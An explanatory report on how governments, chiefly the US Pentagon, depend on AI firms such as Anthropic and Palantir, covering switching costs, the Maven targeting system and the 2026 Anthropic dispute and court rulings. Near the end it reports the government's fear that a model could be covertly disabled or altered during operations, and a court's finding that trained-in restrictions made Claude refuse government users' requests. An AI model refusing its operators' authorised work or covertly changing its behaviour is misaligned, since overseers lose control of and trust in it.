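# Government dependence on AI firms for defence, revenue and administration, and the incentives it creates

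## What does it mean for a government to depend on AI firms?

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) from companies for defence and administration, and collect tax from the same companies and their employees. An AI firm is a company that develops AI models or supplies the chips, cloud computing or software platforms they run on. Firms that train their own general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are AI developers. A government depends on an AI firm when losing it as a supplier or taxpayer would seriously harm the government, and replacing it would be slow or expensive.

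A government's dependence on an AI firm is determined by how much the government would lose if the firm left and how long it would take to replace the firm. Both can be measured, at least roughly. The loss is the work that stops or gets worse, or the tax that no longer arrives. The replacement time runs from the firm's departure until someone else does the job equally well. A large loss that the government can repair in a week doesn't amount to dependence. Spending is a poor guide to dependence. A ministry that spends heavily on laptops doesn't depend on any one maker if another can deliver much the same machine next month, but it may be unable to work without a piece of software that takes up little of its budget.

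### Defence, revenue and administration

The clearest recent case is in defence, where until early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) had authorised for classified settings (Fortune, 2026). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later said in an interview that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 27 February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over its limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude.

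Some of the loss was in routine work. Staff who had used Claude to query large datasets sometimes went back to doing it by hand in Microsoft Excel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that an official had conceded before the break that rival developers were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

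Replacing Anthropic's products took the Pentagon a little over seven months, counting to early October, when it announced that it no longer used them. That figure is only a rough measure. Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that everything on Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for intelligence data, had moved months before. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A replacement may also not yet work as well as the old tool when the old tool is removed.

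Governments can also depend on AI firms for tax revenue. California taxes the shares that AI firms pay to their staff as ordinary income, so the state loses revenue if a few companies' share prices fall or their employees leave. It can't replace those taxpayers through procurement, as it might replace a supplier. Small countries face a similar risk. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) gives the example of Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7% of GDP in 2024, and argues that firms there could deter strict oversight merely by threatening to relocate. The figure measures the output of all technology companies, so it is a poor guide to how much tax revenue the government would lose if AI firms left.

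Administration is the least visible of the three channels. *Technological Sovereignty, Big Tech and the Military-Digital complex* (Crespi, Guarascio and Reljic, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security, whose work includes border control and disaster relief, awarded Amazon a $2.5 billion cloud contract in 2026. The contract covers rented computing, software, professional services and training support. A department that buys all of these from one company may end up short of people who know how to run its systems any other way.

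### The layers of supply

An official who types a question into an AI tool is using products from several firms. A developer supplies the model, which runs on specialised chips, most famously Nvidia's. The chips sit in data centres that a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google rents out. A platform connects the model to the organisation's own data and procedures. Palantir, the company behind Maven, sells such platforms.

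The Pentagon's search for alternatives to Anthropic shows why suppliers need to be counted separately at each layer. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies for its classified networks on 1 May 2026. TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants* names them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud business). Only some of these companies can replace one another. OpenAI's models can take over work from Google's, but OpenAI cannot easily replace a cloud company that holds the department's classified data.

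A government can also depend on one firm's AI through another firm's product. The Pentagon bought Maven from Palantir, but Military Times reported that Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing one model with another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Certification adds further delay. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Military Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department as a whole took about seven months to switch, so his estimate was too long for many of its systems, but it was acting on a cabinet secretary's order, which few organisations can do.

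A government that switches AI models still relies on the same cloud provider, and it has few others to choose from. Crespi and colleagues estimate that US companies held more than 80% of the European cloud market in 2025, with Amazon at 30%, Microsoft at 25%, Google at 15% and other American providers at 12%. European providers held 8.3%. These shares include private customers, so they do not directly measure how much public offices rely on US providers, but they do indicate how few European suppliers a ministry could turn to.

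### What leaving costs

An example with invented numbers illustrates the bargaining position. Suppose an AI service is worth 100 a year to a government, net of its price, and the next-best supplier's service would be worth 80. Moving to that supplier would mean transferring data, rewriting software, certifying the new system and retraining staff, at a total switching cost of 60. A switching cost is the money, time and performance a customer loses by changing supplier.

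A government that leaves gets 80 in the first year and pays 60 for the move, so its outside option, the best it can do if the deal ends, is worth 20. Staying would have brought 100, so it loses 80 by leaving. If the government has kept a second supplier ready, with the connections built, the certificates issued and some staff already using the product, the move costs only 5. The outside option then rises to 75, and the loss from leaving falls to 25.

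| | No second supplier ready | Second supplier ready |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying, per year | 100 | 100 |
| Value of next-best service, per year | 80 | 80 |
| Migration cost, paid once | 60 | 5 |
| Outside option, first year | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of leaving, first year | 80 | 25 |
| Cost of leaving, over three years | 120 | 65 |

Readiness cuts the cost of the move by 55, and the government can weigh this saving against the expense of keeping a second supplier on hand. Readiness does not narrow the gap in quality, which continues to cost 20 in every year after the move.

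A customer is locked in when switching costs so much that it stays with a supplier it would not choose if it were starting afresh. If a government's current AI service is worth 100 a year and a rival's is worth 110, a new customer would pick the rival. But a government that must spend 60 to switch gains only 10 a year, so it needs six years to recover the cost. The best model changes every few months, so officials cannot count on the rival staying ahead that long. If switching cost only 5, the government would recover the cost in half a year.

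The supplier can profit from this without leaving. If it demands a higher price or stricter conditions, a government that looks one year ahead does better to accept any demand that costs it less than 80, or less than 25 if a second supplier is ready. Economists call this danger hold-up, where the supplier changes the terms after the customer has invested in the relationship. Crespi and colleagues argue that states run this risk when they move military data to a commercial cloud, because the firm still owns and operates the cloud, whereas an air force owns its jets. They cite as a precedent SpaceX's decision in 2022 to restrict its Starlink satellite service during the war in Ukraine. Because SpaceX was withholding a service from a foreign army, the case lends less support to their further warning that suppliers will raise prices on their own governments.

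Leverage is the power to win concessions because the other side would lose more if the deal ended, so it depends on the firm's loss as well as the government's. Suppose the firm makes a profit of 10 a year on the contract. If the deal ended, it would lose only that profit, not the whole payment, because it could sell the freed computing capacity to someone else. The government's position looks hopeless if it would lose 80 while the firm would lose 10, and even a government loss of 25 would favour the firm.

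But the state, unlike an ordinary customer, can ban the firm's products, tax it or prosecute it. Singh and Reuel add antitrust suits, export controls and restricted access to chips and to the electricity grid. US law also lets the government designate a supplier a supply chain risk, which allows it to exclude the supplier from its own systems and from its contractors' government work. If the firm sees a one-in-four chance of a measure that would cost it 400, its expected loss from a quarrel rises from 10 to 110, and the advantage shifts from the firm to the government.

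Such a threat has this weight only if the firm believes it, and a court may block the measure. A government that bans the supplier it relies on also loses the 80 itself. With a second supplier ready, it loses only 25, which makes the threat easier to believe.

### Dependence in both directions

A group of economists in Italy has argued for some years that states and large technology companies need each other. In *Blurring Boundaries*, Coveri, Cozza and Guarascio (2024) describe a "mutual dependence" between the US military and the big digital platforms, with three sources. Military research produced the internet and other technologies on which the companies grew. The companies now control cloud systems, undersea cables, patents and skilled staff that modern armed forces cannot do without. They also serve as their government's "eyes and ears", gathering information at home and abroad. In return,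 the state helps them enter foreign markets, takes their side in disputes with other governments and pays for research too risky for private investors.

Much of the evidence is contract data from USAspending.gov, the public record of federal spending. Microsoft won more than $4.4 billion in federal contracts between 2008 and 2022, about three quarters of it from the Pentagon, while Amazon won about $128 million. The authors think these totals are too low because the database omits some of the largest awards. They therefore add awards they found in company documents and the press, such as a $9 billion military cloud contract that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle received in 2022. They also document executives who moved between the companies and defence agencies, and the companies' role in Ukraine.

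Coveri and colleagues rightly concede that none of this is "definitive proof" of mutual dependence. Spending records show what a government bought, but not what it would lose without the supplier, or for how long. The records also count against the version of the thesis in which the companies need the military's money. Microsoft's contracts averaged about $0.3 billion a year, while its revenue in 2022 was $198 billion. Even with a generous allowance for secret contracts, the Pentagon would be a minor customer. Coveri and colleagues sensibly conclude that the platforms bargain from a stronger position than traditional arms makers, which depend largely on military orders. The platforms mostly need market access, diplomatic backing and light regulation from the state, rather than sales.

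The spending data stop in 2022, before the Pentagon began buying language models, and they cover Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. A younger developer with fewer customers might suffer more from losing a government contract.

Crespi and colleagues, who include one of the earlier paper's authors, extend the contract series to 2025 and compare the state to a tenant with a corporate landlord. They also group countries by what they can do about their dependence. The United States has the technology at home, but private companies control it. China's government can use planning and coercion to align its companies. The European Union relies on foreign firms for most of its cloud computing, so it can fine a supplier but cannot direct it as a home government might. This grouping classifies the cases but does not test them. Crespi and colleagues also claim that firms become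 harder to regulate as their tools become harder to replace. That claim concerns structural power, the influence a firm has because the state needs it, even without lobbying, and it requires separate evidence.

Conflict fits into this picture too. The think tank Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes the two sides as "frenemies", who strengthen each other in some episodes and undercut each other in others. Singh and Reuel make a similar point more systematically. They object to accounts in which whatever a company gains in power a state must lose, and they sort events by who acts and whether the other side comes out stronger or weaker. Each of the four combinations gets a case:

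- Meta's platforms, through which foreign actors interfered in US elections, weakened a state.
- The European Union's digital laws constrained companies.
- The Chinese developer DeepSeek strengthened its government through censorship and surveillance.
- The second Trump administration strengthened AI firms by removing rules and backing the construction of data centres.

The cases illustrate the scheme more than they support it, since the authors picked one to fit each combination and, as they acknowledge, had no measure of power to check the result against. Their most useful observation, made among the limitations, is that a company that helps a state with surveillance may make it stronger at first but, over time, unable to govern without the technology. The worked example leaves this out because it holds the migration cost fixed. In practice, data, custom software and habits build up around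 a system and make it more expensive to leave. If each year of use adds 10 to the cost of moving, a government that would lose 80 by leaving today would lose 110 by leaving in three years, even though the service would be worth no more to it.

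## How did armed forces come to rely on a few AI firms?

Armed forces have always bought from private companies, but the US government once kept far more of the necessary knowledge in-house. During the Second World War, its planners set prices and wages and decided who received scarce materials. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) dates the change to the late 1970s, when the government began to leave the development of new technology to companies and reduce its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. The shift sped up in the 1980s and 1990s. Officials expected competition to make innovation faster and cheaper, but defence budgets fell after the Cold War and the suppliers merged. The Pentagon counted 51 prime contractors in aerospace and defence in the 1990s and only five by 2022.

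Toh and Mullins tell this history to argue that the government should rebuild its expertise. The history helps explain why the Pentagon turned to companies for AI with little debate about doing the work itself. The order in which the Pentagon bought its AI explains better than this history why AI firms bargain from a stronger position than arms makers.

### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting units. Its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch, and it wanted software that could pick out vehicles and people. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the backlog with a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

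Google was the Pentagon's main partner on the project at first. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against the work, and the company withdrew. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards and has been the main contractor since. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that Palantir simply took over, because Amazon and Microsoft received at least $50 million for work on the project. Either way, the Pentagon gave the work to other companies instead of bringing it in-house.

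Palantir's early start helped it win later contracts. In May 2023 the Pentagon published a notice justifying a $13 million no-bid purchase of Palantir's software for the Maven Smart System, the project's main product. The Pentagon argued, in a passage Poulson quotes, that rival systems would need "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations", meaning connections to the military's other systems. Palantir had already worked on Maven from 2020 to 2022 under a $91.2 million contract, which gave it time and money to build such connections. A rival without a contract of its own would have struggled to catch up.

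The sums then grew quickly. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The ceiling is the most the department may order, so actual spending may be lower. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a stable place in the budget. The department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

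Large language models arrived later. In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Claude to classified networks. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The four firms were to develop AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for national security missions. xAI received its award even though President Trump had threatened that summer to cancel Musk's government contracts.

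The Pentagon had contracts with four AI developers, but in February 2026 it was still negotiating to bring three of them onto the classified networks where Anthropic's Claude already ran, Axios reported. The department announced agreements with seven companies for those networks on 1 May, after its break with Anthropic. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for its classified cloud systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Harris and Cho count eight companies in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress.

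In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots for everyday office work. It began with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. All three are for unclassified work, such as planning documents and travel forms. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that 1.5 million people were using the portal, compared with 80,000 AI users across the whole department in December. By the end of August the portal had 1.7 million users, in a workforce of about 3 million (Fortune, 2026). The latest figure is more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026).

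Someone who asked one question counts the same in these figures as someone who used the portal all day. The figures show how widely AI has spread, but not how much work would stop without it. The portal also makes its suppliers fairly easy to replace, because a clerk who loses one chatbot can open another from the same page. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". This claim is believable for GenAI.mil but much less so for Maven.

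### Inside the Maven Smart System

Maven gathers information from many sources on one map and lets officers plan and order strikes from the same screen. A computer-vision model draws a box around a possible target in drone or satellite footage. An officer checks the target and turns it into a formal detection with a few clicks. Maven then lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach the target, ranked by time, distance and fuel. The officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

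The system has at least six parts, which come from different suppliers.

| Part | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Drone video, satellite images, radar, intelligence reports | Mostly the armed forces and intelligence agencies, with some data from commercial sellers |
| Computer-vision models | Mark possible targets in images | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and contractors |
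| Data platform and screens | Combine the feeds and hold the steps from detection to strike | Palantir |
| Artificial Intelligence Platform | Connects language models to the data and holds the assistants that users build | Palantir |
| Language model | Answers questions, summarises documents, looks for patterns | Anthropic at first, other developers since 2026 |
| Secure cloud | Runs the software on classified networks | Commercial cloud companies |

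Claude runs inside Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, and most users never deal with its developer, Anthropic. Analysts used Claude to go through the material Maven had collected, identify possible targets and prepare short briefings for senior commanders, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*, which draws on BBC reporting. An official at the geospatial agency estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No published test supports that estimate, which CSIS takes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who does not name the official.

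Accounts differ on who owns Maven. Toh and Mullins write that taxpayers paid for its development but that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, writes that the government owns it. In an October 2026 message reported in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, the Marine Corps also describes Maven as a "government-owned, contractor-operated" platform built on commercial software, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department.

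Both sides may be partly right, because the name Maven covers both a government programme and the software it uses. The government runs the programme and owns the data, but the underlying software looks like Palantir's property. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, introduced Maven in a public demonstration as "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", and the Marine Corps has to buy licences for it, which an outright owner would not need to do. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) records the first licence, which gave listed units unlimited access on the military's secret-level network. A second, which took effect on 1 October 2026, extends access to the whole service, including the reserves. If Palantir and the Pentagon stopped working together, the Pentagon would keep its data but could lose the software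 that makes the data usable.

A military that owns its data may still depend on a contractor to define what the data mean. A command platform needs definitions of what counts as a threat, when a unit is "ready" and when a crisis is escalating. Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, argues that these definitions are contractors' intellectual property and can change without notice. He imagines a platform whose engineers set its warning threshold with one adversary in mind. When a different adversary moves its forces, the platform gives no warning. An experienced analyst sees the danger, but she can't show her commander which of the software's assumptions are wrong because the company keeps them private.

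Kamien's own company sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, so he stands to gain if the Pentagon shares his worry. He also names Palantir's Gotham platform, not Maven, and cites no contract terms. But he identifies a form of dependence that a rule about data ownership would not address. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set common definitions, but he says that work does not yet cover the command platforms.

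### Maven in the war with Iran

Most of the public evidence on Maven's use in combat comes from the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. Terrill reports more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. US forces have also used Maven for strikes in Iraq and Syria.

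The figures come largely from officials who want the armed forces to use Maven more. They show the number of strikes, but not how many targets the analysts had identified correctly or how many the forces would have struck without the software. Faster targeting may also have shifted the bottleneck to munitions. Stanley said that the war had exposed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, although Stanley's demonstration of Maven might give viewers that impression.

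In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, but if the ratio is even roughly right, a headquarters organised around Maven would need about a hundred times as many people to do the same work without it, and it could not find and train them in the middle of a war.

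More and more of the military relies on Maven. It had over 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Stanley told a conference it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Pentagon is now adding logistics, budgets and force readiness to Maven. Each addition gives officers a more complete picture but leaves them with less to fall back on if Maven fails or its supplier withdraws.

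### Why replacing one part disturbs the others

Replacing Maven's language model would take work, even though it is in theory the easiest part to change and Palantir describes its software as able to work with any model. Users and developers had built their prompts and agents around Claude, and two models may respond quite differently to the same instructions. One contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query, according to Air Force Times (2026). A source told the same reporters that Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of its own software.

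Security rules slow the work further. Emil Michael said that connecting a model to classified systems takes far more work than running it on a public cloud, and that he couldn't simply "turn on a few other models". Each change to the model therefore requires work on the platform, the agents and the permissions.

It is uncertain how much the change from Claude harmed operations. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October that it had not hampered them (Belfiore 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but Palantir's sales depend on that being true. Toh and Mullins wrote later that month that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though they relied partly on reports from March. The department did at least keep Maven running through the change.

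Nobody has tried the same with Palantir. A new platform supplier would have to reconnect the data feeds (US Central Command alone had 179 in 2024), recreate the steps that lead from a detection to a strike, and retrain more than 100,000 people. The Pentagon probably depends more on Palantir than on any one developer, even though the developers attract more attention.

### Why armed forces buy and do not build

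Stanley gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's case for buying AI. He calls the department "a commercial-first organization" that licenses products so that the supplier bears the burden of development and improves the product during the licence. Under his plan, the department adapts commercial models with its own data and builds tools only where the market offers nothing suitable. He says newer contracting methods have cut the time to choose a supplier from months to less than ten days.

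The pace of AI development favours buying models over building them. Michael remarked in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) that every month brings another striking advance. A model that took the Pentagon two years to build would be far behind by the time it was ready. But Stanley said that buying one could still take 18 months, from the first public call for proposals to permission to run on military networks.

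Training a model also takes a great deal of computing power, which the Pentagon lacks. James Mazol, a senior research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres, and that secure ones are very expensive. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme in which contractors would operate government-owned data centres. Smith reports that the Pentagon also has trouble competing for specialists and appeals to their patriotism.

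Fear of falling behind rivals makes officials less willing to wait for a home-built alternative. When asked about calls to slow AI development, Stanley said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. An official similarly told Vincent that, with GenAI.mil, the department wanted to deploy new tools faster than its adversaries could adapt. The worry is reasonable, but it weakens the Pentagon's bargaining position, because a buyer that cannot wait has little room to refuse a supplier's terms.

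The argument for buying is convincing for general-purpose language models, which several companies improve at enormous expense for customers around the world. It is weaker for the Maven platform, whose value lies largely in its connections to military data and in how well it fits the way officers plan a strike. The military knows both subjects better than any software company. The government can also build some of the parts itself, as the geospatial agency did when it produced computer-vision models for Maven. Even Toh and Mullins accept that the Pentagon should go on buying commercial technology, but they want it to keep control of the data systems the models rely on and to pay for the staff needed to do so.

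### Allies, Ukraine and China

Several US allies have also bought Palantir's Maven platform. NATO completed its purchase of a version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO's command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to start integrating the system in April or May 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). Some allies use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, so a member that chose another product might have to find a new way to exchange information with the others.

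Britain announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 to develop AI for military decisions and targeting. The government identified opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*. That figure covers possible work rather than a signed contract.

Poland has gone further in trying to limit what its supplier can do. On 27 November 2026 it signed a five-year agreement worth about $300 million to bring Maven, under the name Saturn, to every branch of its armed forces. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that the keys, servers and information would belong exclusively to the Polish military, as reported in TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The ministry added that Palantir could not access the data or control the system remotely. If the arrangement works as described, Palantir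 could not switch Saturn off from abroad, but Poland would still need the company for updates and repairs, and for a new licence after five years. Protesters had demanded an independent review of the risks before the signing, apparently without success.

Other European governments are moving away from Palantir. Spain plans to let a military intelligence contract expire at the end of 2026, according to El País, and the Danish armed forces have been told to stop negotiating for Maven, according to the news site Altinget. VietNamNet's *Ba Lan đặt cược vào công nghệ AI chiến trường của Mỹ* cites both reports. European alternatives include products from Germany's Helsing and France's Thales, but some European suppliers are small. Sweden's Saab agreed in June to pay €11.1 million for a tenth of Comand AI, a French maker of battlefield software. At that price, the whole company is worth about €111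 million, less than half of what Poland will pay Palantir.

Foreign buyers also depend on the US government's permission. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and lifted them 18 days later, according to Harris and Cho. An ally that had built its planning around one of those models could have lost access through a decision that neither it nor Anthropic had made. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's European business, told Bloomberg in October that Europe would have to accept some dependence on American technology.

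Ukraine's forces depend on SpaceX's Starlink satellites for communication at the front, and no other supplier could offer a comparable service when Russia invaded in 2022. Musk, who controls SpaceX, wrote in March 2025 that the Ukrainian front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service and would look elsewhere if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk then promised never to cut Ukraine off. The sum is small compared with Maven's budget, but the possible loss was far greater, and Ukraine was not paying most of the bill itself.

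China's armed forces can buy from Chinese developers, and the Chinese government has much more power over those developers than Washington has over American ones. Several of them, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An army unit can keep running such a model on its own machines whatever the developer later decides, but it still needs the developer for a better version. C4ISRNET reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had also used models from the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems.

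## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about leverage?

In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, then its only supplier of AI models for classified work, to drop its last limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon expelled it. Each then had to manage without the other, which gives some idea of how much they had needed each other.

### Two refusals and an ultimatum

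Judge Rita Lin set out most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision. These bans did not trouble the Pentagon at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

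The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft clauses.

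Amodei defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and the ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself. The weapons objection could lapse as models improve, but better models would not resolve the surveillance objection, which is about what the law should forbid. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

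Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Hegseth also overstated his alternatives, since Claude was still the only model running on the classified networks.

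Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani 2026, *Judge*).

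Trump also warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. The government would not have needed that threat if it could have stopped using Anthropic's technology immediately.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two statutes, Section 3252 of the defence code and Section 4713, which comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security. The two are similar, but small differences in their wording later mattered a great deal. Congress requires challenges under Section 4713 to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to file two separate cases, and it filed both on 9 March.

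| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
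| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's wider ban and the designation under Section 3252, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

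After April, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own contracts, but civilian agencies could use it, and so could private companies in their other business. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the department reaffirmed the surviving designation on 3 June.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By August the government had abandoned its most alarming argument, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael had warned of this in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation. Two Anthropic executives replied in court declarations that this was impossible because, after the company delivers a model to the Pentagon, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its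 cloud providers test before approving it.

The government did not dispute any of this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could do the same, and that officials had given no reason to expect Anthropic to do it.

Lin concluded that officials distrusted Anthropic because it had criticised them in public, and that the First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for such criticism. Her evidence came largely from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. Anthropic's usage policy had contained the two bans for about two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

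She also found that the government had violated due process by blacklisting Anthropic without first giving it notice or a chance to reply. In a reply, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. She read Section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Congress requires an explanation of why milder measures would fail, and Hegseth had not given one. The Pentagon's rules call for its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was then negotiating the contract, made the assessment.

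Hegseth's ban on all commerce between Anthropic and military contractors was potentially the most damaging measure. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which are both military contractors, and it might have struggled to run its models for anyone if they had obeyed the ban literally. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

Lin's findings on the statute and on procedure are stronger than her finding on motive. Hegseth tied the designation to a contract term when he threatened it on 24 February, after weeks of press coverage of the dispute but before Amodei's public statement. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. Lin took the email as evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic was dangerous. The email also suggests that the designation was a bargaining threat,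 which the Pentagon might have withdrawn if Anthropic had signed. Such a threat could still be illegal, but its main purpose would have been to change the contract, and the public punishment would have been a means of doing so.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, Katsas wrote, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude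 might "fail to engage" when needed (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

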